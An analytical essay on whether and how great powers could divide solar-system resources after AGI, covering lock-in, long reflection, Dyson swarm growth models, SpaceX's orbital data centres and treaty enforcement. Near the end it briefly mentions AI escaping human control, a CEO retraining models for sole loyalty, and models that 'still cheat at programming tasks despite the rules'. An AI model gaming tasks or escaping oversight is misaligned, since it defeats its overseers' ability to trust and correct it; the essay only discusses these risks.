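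The reply is more convincing for AI safety than it would be for space. If a training method might kill everybody, both presidents have some interest in finding out whether it is dangerous, and even a crude argument between them could help them find out. But two countries dividing up asteroids are competing, since each asteroid one gets is unavailable to the other. The result would therefore depend almost entirely on their relative bargaining power when they made the treaty.

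Plan A's team saw this danger and, as *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* notes, warned in the space supplement that people who expect bargaining power to decide how the future is divided will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The obvious remedy is to write the formula into the agreement at the start, so that later votes cannot change it. In the Intelsat-style project, this would mean replacing "a fair share" with a number.

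### The official talks of 2026

Governments have not come close to negotiating any of this. President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the United States and China agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that they had not formally discussed the risks of AI for two years, and that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming talks would be about "AI protocols".

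Before the September session, the Center for American Progress urged the US and China to discuss the risk of humans losing control of advanced models, and advised against expecting a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* listed unsettled issues, including who should attend, how to treat open-source models, China's access to American models, and export controls on chips. Late that month, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to continue the dialogue. None of these topics concerns space resources.

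The voluntary White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. None of those terms concerns who may own or capture anything in space, though officials may have raised the subject in private.

Earlier US–China contacts suggest how space might eventually enter the talks. A meeting in May 2024 led later that year to a joint position that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In Brookings' account of such understandings, each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so they negotiated only when and how to announce the policy. They could make similar announcements about space, each declaring that it would not capture resources on a large scale without the other's consent. Neither would have to give up anything it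 can use today or promise the other a share.

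## Would early allocation lock in power too soon?

Declarations of that kind would leave ownership undecided, which many people who worry about the long-term future would prefer because they fear lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to change for a long time. MacAskill's Forethought essay on the subject uses a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. By this definition, an event locks in a feature of the world if the feature's long-run outcome was quite uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. If the United States and China divided the solar system, both might change beyond recognition over the next thousand years, but India, or a federation of digital minds, would be very unlikely ever to own half the sunlight.

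People have several different reasons for this fear, and most of the reasons count only against some kinds of allocation.

### Deciding before anyone knows enough

Toby Ord and MacAskill both favour a "long reflection". In Ord's version, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then takes as long as it needs to work out what the best future would be, and only then starts to create it. The case for this usually starts with past societies, many of which kept slaves, beat children and subordinated women without thinking it wrong. People today are therefore probably making similarly serious moral errors. If they divide space based on those errors, their descendants might have to live with the result for billions of years.

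Early agreements can also cause trouble when the parties don't know basic facts. *Carving up the Future* compares early decisions about space with the treaty that Spain and Portugal negotiated within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps of the lands they were dividing, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean, and Columbus insisted until he died that he had reached Asia. The negotiators drew a line down the Atlantic but did not say where the two halves met on the other side of the globe. After Magellan's expedition crossed the Pacific, both countries claimed the Spice Islands, and they needed another treaty in 1529.

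A treaty that gave each power a list of asteroids could go wrong in the same way if orbits close to the Sun turned out to be more valuable. Giving each power a percentage of everything would avoid that. Errors about values are harder to avoid, because they might concern what the resources are for, or whether anyone should own them at all. But even these errors are mainly a reason to avoid an allocation that is both permanent and complete. If the powers divided a tenth of the resources for 20 years, people could still decide nearly everything during a long reflection.

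Nobody knows how long the reflection would take. In Plan A, superintelligent AI first solves what philosophical problems it can, then helps governments plan the settlement of space. Astral Codex Ten argues that people should be willing to delay superintelligence itself until 2100 if their AIs need that long to be sure of getting it right. The same post warns that agreements break down. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If Plan A's agreement had the same risk of breaking down in every decade as Plan A expects in the first, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

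Reflection before allocation can last only as long as something stops people from taking the resources. To do that for a century, a body would have to control access to space, watch how people used AI, and defeat anyone who tried to overthrow it. Such a body could itself lock in power, and a critic of one such proposal thinks it would come uncomfortably close to a world dictatorship.

### People who cannot sign

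Spain and Portugal exempted land that already had a Christian ruler, but they did not consult the people who lived in the Americas. A treaty between the United States and China would leave out the six billion people who live elsewhere, everyone born later, and any digital minds that matter morally.

Early allocation does more harm to later claimants if the first owners use the resources up. Collecting sunlight this year takes nothing from next century's supply, so a 20-year licence to collect it does later claimants little harm, provided it really ends. An asteroid is much harder to hand back once somebody has turned it into solar collectors.

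The parties could also set a share aside for those who cannot take part. Each power would lose little of the deal's benefit if both care about orders of magnitude, as Moorhouse assumes in his case for early deals. If the two powers in his example reserved half of the 10,000 units, each would get 2,500 instead of 5,000 but would keep 82 per cent of the utility it gains by avoiding a race. However, somebody would have to manage the reserve, and trustees appointed by the two powers might favour those powers' interests over those of future people.

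Asking for consent later is a limited safeguard, because the beings asked could have been designed to give it. MacAskill expects AIs to make up the vast majority of beings created after AGI, and their makers will be able to choose what those AIs want. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because the regime would have designed them to. The owner of half the solar system could likewise fill it with minds that approved of the division. But this could also happen if allocation were delayed, since whoever made the most minds in the meantime would bring the most supporters to the eventual negotiations.

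MacAskill also suggests, in his Forethought essay on practical steps, that AIs might receive economic rights, so that people would have to pay them for their work. If this happened after all space resources had been divided among humans, AIs could acquire them only as gifts or by buying them from people who had got them for nothing. AIs would therefore have good reason to object to a complete division, even one that was fair among humans, but much less reason to object to a division that kept a large reserve.

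### Copying today's inequalities

MacAskill points out that a first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would favour the richest. Moorhouse adds that the wealthy and well connected may be the first to understand what a claim is worth, as insiders were when Russia issued privatisation vouchers. After AGI, someone who had sold a claim too cheaply could not make up the loss by working.

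Current law offers some protection against investors buying up poor people's future shares of the Sun. In most common-law countries, people generally can't assign income they expect from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Moorhouse concludes that courts today would not recognise a deal over a distribution of space resources that might never happen.

It is less clear whether waiting would make the division fairer. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that people now accept inequality because it seems to reward talent and hard work, or because they hope to become rich themselves. If AI did all the work, those reasons would disappear and support for redistribution should grow. Public opinion may shift that way, but governments that no longer need their citizens as workers or soldiers have less reason to listen to it. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country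 or alliance far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead could grow quickly. If so, today's distribution of power, though unfair, may be more equal than the one a later division would be based on.

The worry that early allocation would carry existing inequality into space is a strong objection to claims that people can sell freely and to shares based on bargaining power, but it has little force against equal shares that nobody can sell. If power is about to become more concentrated, the same worry is a reason to assign those equal shares early.

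### The scramble before a cut-off

If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a strong reason to grab as much as they can first. A critic of *AI 2040*'s epilogue thinks they would take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose anything that might delay their gains, including safety measures. People in Silicon Valley already joke about having only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass".

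Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* replies that the people who worry about a few oligarchs owning everything are mostly well off, and that such a future is unlikely. Even then, it argues, the worst they should expect is a habitable moon in one of the galaxies owned by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. It suggests they would do better to spend these years on something that future historians will admire. This is good advice for an anxious programmer, but it would be less reassuring to a government that expected its rival to get far more than it did.

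Turning shares in AI companies into shares of space would also reward people who invested over those who stayed out for the sake of safety. One commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom's proposal for widely held AI companies, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion to avoid contributing to existential risk. Anthropic was later planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The commenter objected that Bostrom's plan seemed to legitimise giving founders and early investors extra ownership of the universe.

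Fisheries managers face this problem when they plan to base permanent quotas on past catches, because fishers then have a reason to fish harder and build up a record. One remedy is to count only catches from years that are already over. The United States introduced individual quotas for Alaskan halibut in 1995 and based them on catches between 1984 and 1990.

An allocation of space could likewise use population figures from a past year, or give every living person the same amount. There is an incentive to grab more beforehand when shares depend on wealth or strength and are measured some time after the allocation is announced. A promise to settle ownership in 20 years, on terms still to be negotiated, creates both conditions. An immediate and final division would end the scramble if everyone believed it was final. The incentive to grab is therefore a better argument against announcing an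 allocation before setting its terms than against allocating early.

### What waiting would rule out

If ownership is left undecided, whoever reaches the resources first may settle it as permanently as any treaty would, so waiting does not keep every option open. Two great powers also can't insure each other against losing once they know which of them has won.

In his Forethought essay, Moorhouse describes a stranger case, in which learning the truth about morality would prevent a deal. Ava is strongly motivated to do good, but only if there are objective facts about what is good. Ben's motives don't depend on whether such facts exist. They could agree that Ben will give Ava resources if the facts turn out to exist, and that Ava will give Ben resources if they don't. This gives Ava more resources in the case where she has most use for them and compensates Ben in the other. They might agree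 in advance on an AI to judge whether the facts exist. If they waited until a long reflection had answered the question, whoever stood to lose would have no reason to agree.

Moorhouse thinks such deals would tend to shift resources towards people who act on the true moral view, whatever it is. That holds only if the AI judge gets the answer right. A developer who trained it to favour one answer could give the wrong people a large part of the solar system. The case for settling ownership early seems much stronger for the great powers, because they need only agree on who has won.

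Division among several holders should also preserve more possibilities than a single winner would. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people must defend their views against objections, and that a dictator need never hear any. Two rival owners would at least have to hear each other's objections. But each could also permanently fix the values of its own half. Two fixed moral codes would be better than one, but still far from the openness that supporters of a long reflection want to protect.

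### Safeguards and what they cost

Moorhouse accepts that people may make early deals that they later recognise as unwise. He proposes several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals, and admits that none is foolproof.

A test of understanding would let people trade their claims only after showing that they understood what they were giving up. Society already stops children from marrying or taking on debt for similar reasons. Moorhouse would like the test to screen for good judgement as well as knowledge, but he notes that people disagree widely about how strict the requirements should be for euthanasia or organ donation. Tests can also be abused, as when officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. A trading test would do less damage, since people who failed it would keep their claims. It would not help with treaties, because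 no one can force national leaders to take it.

Clauses that void ill-judged deals would apply after the deals are made. Courts can already release people from contracts that are grossly unfair, or that they signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Moorhouse would allow a review to cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it, given what that side could have known at the time. Bad luck would not count. For example, a homeowner who buys fire insurance hasn't made a mistake just because the house never burns down.

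If a deal could be cancelled as a mistake, a power that had insured itself against losing and then won would have a strong incentive to claim that it had signed by mistake. That possibility would weaken the insurance. In Moorhouse's example, a one-in-ten chance that the deal would become void once a winner emerged would lower its value to each side from 5,000 units to about 3,400. The parties could agree when they sign that a future AI model will judge such claims, but whoever trained that model would then have a great deal of power over the solar system. Cancelling a sale also could not restore an asteroid that the buyer had already taken apart.

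A cap on how much people may commit looks more robust because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge wisdom. In Moorhouse's example, nobody could stake more than 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. The richest of the ten people in the earlier example could then never hold more than 19 per cent of space. Without a cap, he would end up with about half if the claims were worth as much as everything on Earth. The cap would have to cover a whole lifetime, since someone who sold a tenth of their remaining claim every year would have sold more than half after seven years. Moorhouse also mentions capping what any one person may own. That cap would have to be far lower, because at 10 per cent, ten people could own the entire solar system.

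A cap also blocks sensible deals. A group that wanted to pool its members' claims and build a society among the asteroids could use only a tenth of them. For the great powers, though, a small deal could achieve a lot. Suppose they divided only 1,000 of Moorhouse's 10,000 units equally, and the winner of a race took the other 9,000. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, each side would value this as much as about 2,180 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for a race without a deal. Dividing a tenth of the resources would secure about two fifths of the joint gain. The other nine tenths would still go to the winner, so anyone who wanted to save them for a long reflection would also need a moratorium.

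Moorhouse suggests limits on how owners use their resources, which would not change anyone's share. But he also suggests that early deals could settle only who owns the resources and leave plans for using them until later, so that people could keep thinking about values after the division. These suggestions are hard to combine because early limits would reflect today's moral views. Even an obvious limit may be difficult to write. *AI 2040* accepts that advanced AI might have to think hard about exactly where a ban on torture should apply.

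Once resources are allocated, new limits on how owners use them would need the owners' consent or an authority able to overrule them. A treaty could allow new limits by, say, a two-thirds vote, but owners would then value their shares less, and anyone who controlled two thirds of the votes would in effect control everyone's property. If every owner had a veto instead, one owner who wanted to be cruel could block a ban on cruelty.

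### How long an early division would last

These dangers would be much smaller if early allocations soon stopped being binding, as many have in the past. Portuguese settlers pushed far west of the line their king had accepted in 1494, and in 1750 Spain agreed to let Portugal keep much of the land they had taken. The early division still had a lasting effect, since Brazilians speak Portuguese today. A commenter replying to a warning about space settlement expected people's values to adapt as society develops, too.

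MacAskill answers that constant change so far does not show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not determine what their successors would value, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. AGI could remove all three obstacles.

He describes how two countries could make a treaty last indefinitely. They would train an AGI to enforce the text, and ensure that every military and police robot in both countries obeyed the treaty. They would store copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, the original version could check that they still followed the treaty, much as American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant in the Constitution if he were still alive.

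A group might not need such a system at the start. If it could make itself secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are) by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and he does not claim to be confident that those events will happen.

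If he is right that early arrangements could last, a careless treaty would be very dangerous, but so would a careless delay that let one country take everything. His argument doesn't establish which mistake is more likely.

Progress in reading an AI's goals from its internal workings would help to settle how long treaties could last, because the scheme depends on each country being able to confirm that the other's AIs follow the treaty. If inspectors can't confirm this, an early treaty would probably be easier to escape, for better and worse. Military technology would also affect how long ownership lasts. MacAskill thinks that owners might hold star systems indefinitely because defending one could be far easier than attacking it. That argument may not apply to the solar system, where rival owners would be light-minutes or light-hours apart instead of light-years, and their collectors would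 be large, visible targets.

The value of waiting also depends on whether reflection brings people's views closer together. Researchers could start studying this now by giving people with opposed values months of good AI advice and seeing whether they converge. A long reflection would be worth considerable risk if most of them moved towards similar conclusions, but waiting would gain much less if they mostly became better at defending their original views. MacAskill warns that this entrenchment could become more common once people can edit their own beliefs and preferences, since a zealot might choose never to doubt their views again.

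## How far ahead the first to industrialise space would be

How long people can deliberate before allocating space resources depends partly on how fast the first space industry would outgrow later ones. The case for allocating early and the doubt that an allocation would last both rest on the assumption that this growth would be self-reinforcing. Solar collectors would power mines, and the mines would supply material for more collectors. If this cycle works, a small head start could become a very large difference in size.

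### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) models this cycle for a project that dismantles Mercury to build a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, meaning that they work out what known physics allows without predicting when anyone could do it. They also assume that machines can do any task that people can, including building more machines.

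Their project starts with one square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury. The collectors convert a third of the sunlight they catch into usable energy. A tenth of that energy throws rock off the planet, at about nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half the rock is suitable for making collectors, and it takes five years to turn that rock into collectors in the right orbit. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The final batch of rock would need another five years to become collectors.

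In the model, the area of collectors doubles about every eight months, though people discussing the paper online often mistake the five-year delay for the doubling time. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors can power the lifting of roughly a million tonnes of rock a year. Half of that rock is usable, and at the paper's figure of about 4 kilograms of reflective material per square metre, it is enough for some 130 square kilometres of new collectors. Enclosing the Sun takes 4.2×10^16 square kilometres, which is about 55 doublings from the first one, spread over 36 years. Nearly all the mass leaves in the last four years because they contain six doublings.

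Processing time is the main limit on growth. If it were one year instead of five, the same assumptions would give a doubling time of about ten weeks, and the whole project would take roughly 11 years.

The model also omits things that would slow the work down. It includes the energy for processing rock, but not the mines, launchers and factories needed. Heat may be a bigger problem. Half of Mercury would leave in the final eight months, and lifting that much rock would take more than 10^22 watts. If only 1 per cent of that power ended up as heat in the ground, the surface would have to reach nearly 3,000°C to radiate it away, far above the melting point of iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling the core. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman likes the paper as exploratory engineering but criticises its plan for Mercury.

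Asteroids would be easier to keep cool, because many small bodies have far more surface for their mass than one large one. But the main asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, so a complete swarm made from it would need collectors more than a hundred times lighter. This may be possible because Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of each collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

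### What a latecomer would have to pay

An essay on space governance extends the model to two competing builders. Near completion, after about 36 years, the first has roughly five times as much energy as the second. With a doubling every eight months, that corresponds to a head start of about a year and a half. The essay also calculates that the first builder's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five, and it treats the cost of catching up as growing by the same multiples. If someone spent $500 million to start the cycle and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

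The multiples come from the model, but the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The essay's other forecasts are judgements. Its author expects construction to begin between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years. The estimate of how long construction takes comes mostly from an unpublished version of the model, and the author describes it as a subjective opinion. The author also suggests that the leader could use a five-fold energy advantage to destroy its rival, but acknowledges that it is unclear exactly how.

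The essay wrongly claims that 0.1 per cent of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than the Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8×10^23 watts, which is about two million times the sunlight reaching the Earth and 38 billion times humanity's present energy use, which Shulman puts at 10^13 watts. The related claim that a builder with 0.1 per cent of a swarm is at least 80 per cent of the way to finishing is correct in the Mercury model, because the last thousand-fold increase takes only ten of the 55 doublings.

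The estimated price of catching up is probably too high. It assumes that collectors cost as much four years later and that the latecomer is no richer. If the Earth's economy doubled every year over those four years, it would be 16 times larger, so a bill 80 times as large would be only five times as large relative to the economy. The latecomer could also copy designs that the leader had paid to develop.

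Growth could be much faster than in either version. A commenter on the essay proposed starting with a colony of 10^9 kilograms. Mercury's mass is about 10^23 kilograms, which is 14 orders of magnitude larger, so the colony would need about 47 doublings to match it. At one doubling a month, that would take just under four years. The commenter set aside constraints such as heat. Someone in another discussion estimated six months at the same doubling rate, but six doublings would increase the colony's mass only 64-fold.

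The same commenter argued that nobody would get a long head start if growth were this fast. Anyone with machines that could copy themselves in space could presumably use them on Earth too. Every country that had them would race to expand, because waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

How close together rivals would have to start depends on the doubling time. Suppose two builders start at different times with colonies of the same size, grow at the same rate and leave each other alone until they are using all the sunlight. The first builder's final share would be as follows.

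| Doubling time | One month's head start | Six months' head start | One year's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 51% | 59% | 67% |
| Eight months | 52% | 63% | 74% |
| Three months | 56% | 80% | 94% |
| One month | 67% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If industry doubles about once a year, rivals who start within months of each other end up with similar shares of the Sun. If it doubles every month, even a short delay is enough to lose most of it. A latecomer can compensate by starting with a larger colony. A colony ten times the size is 3.3 doublings ahead, which makes up for a delay of more than two years at the Mercury model's growth rate, but little more than three months at monthly doubling.

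The essay's author replied that somebody might still get well ahead. A company might already own mines and factories in space, a government might make an investment that others thought absurdly large, or rivals might be too busy fighting for survival on Earth to respond. These scenarios are plausible, but they depend on other countries failing to react, even though the technology would make the danger fairly obvious.

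### Winning on Earth first

The essay divides the contest into three stages: control of the Earth through AI or self-copying machines, control of the Sun's energy through a Dyson swarm, and control of the galaxy. The author guesses that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the second about 30 per cent, and the third almost nothing. Anyone who dominated the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars, and if nobody dominated it, several powers would probably spread through the galaxy together.

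Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how someone could win at the first stage without a war. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. After AGI, however, a country could turn output directly into more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so that larger economies might grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

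Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant.

Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60 and 40 units of output. By the time the larger has grown ten-fold, to 600, the smaller has reached only 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller has about 118, so the larger produces 98 per cent of the total. The larger bloc has then doubled its output fewer than seven times, and the sunlight reaching Earth allows about 14 doublings, so one bloc could come to dominate before anybody had built much in space.

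A country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world by breaking off trade only if it had more than half of world output. Otherwise, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eight-fold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a comparable advance could take the United States to about 70 per cent. Breaking off trade might at first cut the country's output to a third of its previous level, but an economy that doubled every few months would recover quickly.

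Forethought gives more weight to the objection that technology spreads between countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems' advice to German factories, so many of the new robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

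A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected secrets to be easier to keep once AIs did the research, because no humans would know them and rivals would have nobody to recruit as a spy. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Another participant thought that AI software would eventually stop improving so fast, and that other countries would then get systems about as good. If factories still needed many years to multiply, those countries would have time to catch up. The disagreement is largely about whether the leader's advantage in AI would last longer than the industrial build-up.

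Space could still matter after one country had come to dominate Earth. Forethought doesn't settle whether a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the solar system or more than 90. Even a proportional share would help preserve its lead, because other countries could no longer catch up once it reached the limits of growth on Earth. The more likely it is that one country will dominate Earth, the less a rule about space can do to prevent domination, but such a rule might still keep it from becoming permanent.

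### Hiding, shading and blocking

A head start is worth more if nobody notices it. The essay's author thinks a builder might briefly pass off its early work as ordinary asteroid mining, partly because telescopes on Earth would struggle to see thin collectors so far away, but gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. One reader compared the gap between today's space technology and a self-copying factory in deep space to that between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to hide. Collectors also give off heat, so they would become easier to detect with infrared telescopes as they multiplied.

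Later, collectors closer to the Sun could shade those further out. According to the essay, this could start a race towards ever closer orbits until the equipment overheated or melted. Whoever had the best design would then win. The leader would be vulnerable too, because enclosing the Sun at half the distance takes only a quarter of the collector area. A latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could therefore shade an established swarm.

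A leader might also try to stop others from leaving Earth. The research organisation RAND points out that American military discussions often use "first mover" for whoever attacks first. Others use the term when discussing acquiring new equipment. A leader that denied others access to space would be a first mover in both senses, because it would build there first and then attack to remain the only one.

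Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* examines whether someone could leave Earth and then stop others from following by filling orbits with debris. Even on worst-case assumptions, accidental collisions would produce far too little debris to stop launches. Deliberate pollution could make the most useful orbits unusable, but rockets could probably still pass through except on very pessimistic assumptions. Launch vehicles carry little shielding today, and better shielding would add a manageable amount of weight. Moorhouse was therefore not very worried that a well-resourced country would be kept out of space. Inspecting payloads before launch would reduce the risk further.

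Other methods may be more effective than debris. Armed forces already think about shooting down missiles as they climb, and a power that could do this reliably might also be able to stop civilian rockets. However, it could not do so secretly, and it would probably need military dominance on Earth already.

### The industry in late 2026

For now, companies are mainly trying to move computing into orbit. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites for a project it calls Starmind. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX must have the first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040, or lose the authorisation. These deadlines prevent a company from reserving orbits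 indefinitely without using them, but they also favour whichever company can fill orbits fastest.

SpaceX intends to start much earlier. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that Elon Musk promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027, while Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) gives the third quarter. The satellites would fly on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, which placed 26 communications satellites in orbit on each of its test flights on 28 September and 13 November. On 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space, as Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*.

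A million satellites is an enormous number. Humanity has launched only about 28,000 since 1957. If each lasted five years, SpaceX would need to launch 200,000 a year just to replace them. Starship can carry at most 60 of the next Starlink satellites, and at that rate replacements alone would take nine flights a day. Amazon's satellite business suggested that deployment could take centuries, according to Mathur, in *Data centres in space?*

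The economics are also uncertain. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground today, and thinks they are unlikely to compete on cost. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) is more optimistic, calculating that they could match costs on Earth if launching a kilogram cost about $100, compared with roughly $1,500 when the report was published in May. One reader replied that the analysis gave too little weight to how complex satellites are.

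SpaceX has several competitors. Google and the start-up Starcloud have operated AI processors in orbit, Blue Origin has applied to build its own constellation, and a Chinese project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites. But Forethought judged the closest competitors to SpaceX's Starship to be three to five years behind. If industry in space doubled every eight months, a lead of that length would make the leader's roughly 20 to 180 times as large. But a lead in rockets may not become a lead in self-copying factories, and competitors may catch up before such factories exist. SpaceX also owns xAI, a leading AI developer, so it already has two of the main requirements, rockets and AI.

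The planned constellation would still be tiny compared with a Dyson swarm. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so a million of them would produce at most 250 gigawatts, about 2.5 per cent of humanity's present energy use. That output would have to double about 50 times to match the Sun's. It is nevertheless more than 80 times the usable power available at the start of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury. In their plan, though, collectors power machines that make more collectors, whereas every Starmind satellite would have to come from a factory on Earth.

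Nobody yet mines in space on an industrial scale. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) puts the global space economy above $600 billion and describes ambitious national programmes to explore the Moon. Karman+ and AstroForge have each raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, but AstroForge lost contact with its Odin probe soon after launch in February 2025. Government missions have brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material in total. The million-tonne colony in the four-year calculation would weigh nearly 70 times as much as everything people now have in Earth orbit.

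## Could an allocation be enforced against the leader?

Two powers could sign a deal to share the solar system, and a few years later one of them could be far enough ahead to take all of it. Moorhouse acknowledges in his Forethought essay on early deals that a power confident it could seize most of the resources has a strong selfish reason to break its promise. Neither sanctions nor a bad reputation will deter a country that is about to dominate everyone who might object. Some sceptics go further and think it is pointless to discuss who should own the Sun's energy, because neither treaties nor property will survive superintelligence.

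### What a title is worth

Sceptics point out that property has always depended on force, either the owner's or a state's. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. If the head of an AI company had a superintelligence that obeyed only him, he would be unlikely to resign just because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. A superintelligence that obeyed nobody would have even less reason to respect a human's claim to an asteroid, and if it did respect property, it could probably persuade the owners to sign theirs away. Several such AIs might recognise one another's property, but humans would not be part of that arrangement. Even a benevolent superintelligence would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

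If AI escapes human control, no division of resources among humans matters, however early they make it. That is a reason to make AI safe, but it doesn't settle what to do about ownership if the effort succeeds. An obedient superintelligence is the harder case, because the leader who commands it is the party that an allocation has to restrain.

One defender of taking property seriously replied that AI companies already train their systems to follow published rules, much like the instructions a good remote employee might get to serve the users, obey national law, and defer to the board. He expects superintelligence to arrive soon after AI that works like a good employee, leaving little time to change this approach. A chief executive who wanted the AI's sole loyalty would have to replace his safety researchers with equally competent accomplices, retrain every important model over several months,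 and keep anyone from alerting the government. Without such a plot, money and existing institutions might carry over because nobody had time to replace them. Others answered that a whole company could do what its chief executive could not do alone, and that today's models still cheat at programming tasks despite the rules.

Another reply was that property can emerge without any government. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled contests between animals over a prize. Animals that defend what they already hold, and give way when another got there first, do better than animals that always fight or always yield. Wolf packs tracked with collars behave similarly, mostly stopping at sharp boundaries. But in Maynard Smith's model, respect for ownership is stable only if the harm from losing a fight is greater than the value of the prize. The model also assumes that the contestants are equally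 strong. A leader in space would be competing for an enormous prize against a rival that could barely hurt it.

The sceptics therefore seem right about a leader that can win at almost no risk, but they are much less convincing about two powers that could still badly damage each other. Most of the enforcement problem concerns cases between these extremes.

### When a leader would keep its promise

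Countries often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two powers each gain 5 units a year by cooperating. A power that cheats gets 8 units that year but only 1 a year afterwards, because the other never cooperates again. Let δ be what a unit received next year is worth today, so that a very patient government has a δ close to 1. Cooperation is the better choice if

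5 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 8 + δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Nearly any government is patient enough for that.

Now suppose that cheating gives the leader all 10 units every year from then on. Those gains are worth 10 ÷ (1 − δ), which is twice the value of cooperating for any δ. Patience no longer discourages cheating, because the leader doesn't sacrifice later gains by ending cooperation, so only the chance that the attempt will fail can deter the leader.

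Call the chance of success q, and take the payoffs from Moorhouse's case for fixed shares: 5,000 units for keeping the deal, 10,000 for breaking it successfully and 1 for trying and failing. A leader with linear utility keeps the deal only if

5,000 ≥ 10,000q + (1 − q),

so q must be below about 50 per cent. With logarithmic utility the condition is 3.70 ≥ 4q, and the leader keeps the deal as long as q is below about 92 per cent. A government that already has half of everything and values more of it only modestly would need to be very sure of itself before it cheated.

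But these limits apply only if failure is ruinous. If the other side could take back only part of the leader's share, the leader would accept much worse odds.

| Units left after a failed attempt | Linear utility: keeps the deal if q is below | Logarithmic utility: keeps the deal if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 70% |
| 2,500 | 33% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 17% | 24% |

A larger guaranteed share also makes the leader easier to restrain. If the leader is guaranteed 8,000 units and would be ruined by a failed attempt to take more, breaking the deal is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent with linear utility, or about 98 per cent with logarithmic utility. Shares based on each party's odds of winning are less equal than an even split, but they give the stronger party less reason to break the deal.

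The leader can keep the deal for decades and break it only when a breakthrough makes success nearly certain. If such a breakthrough had a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, the deal would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. The weaker side would know this, and might attack first if it saw the leader's chances rising.

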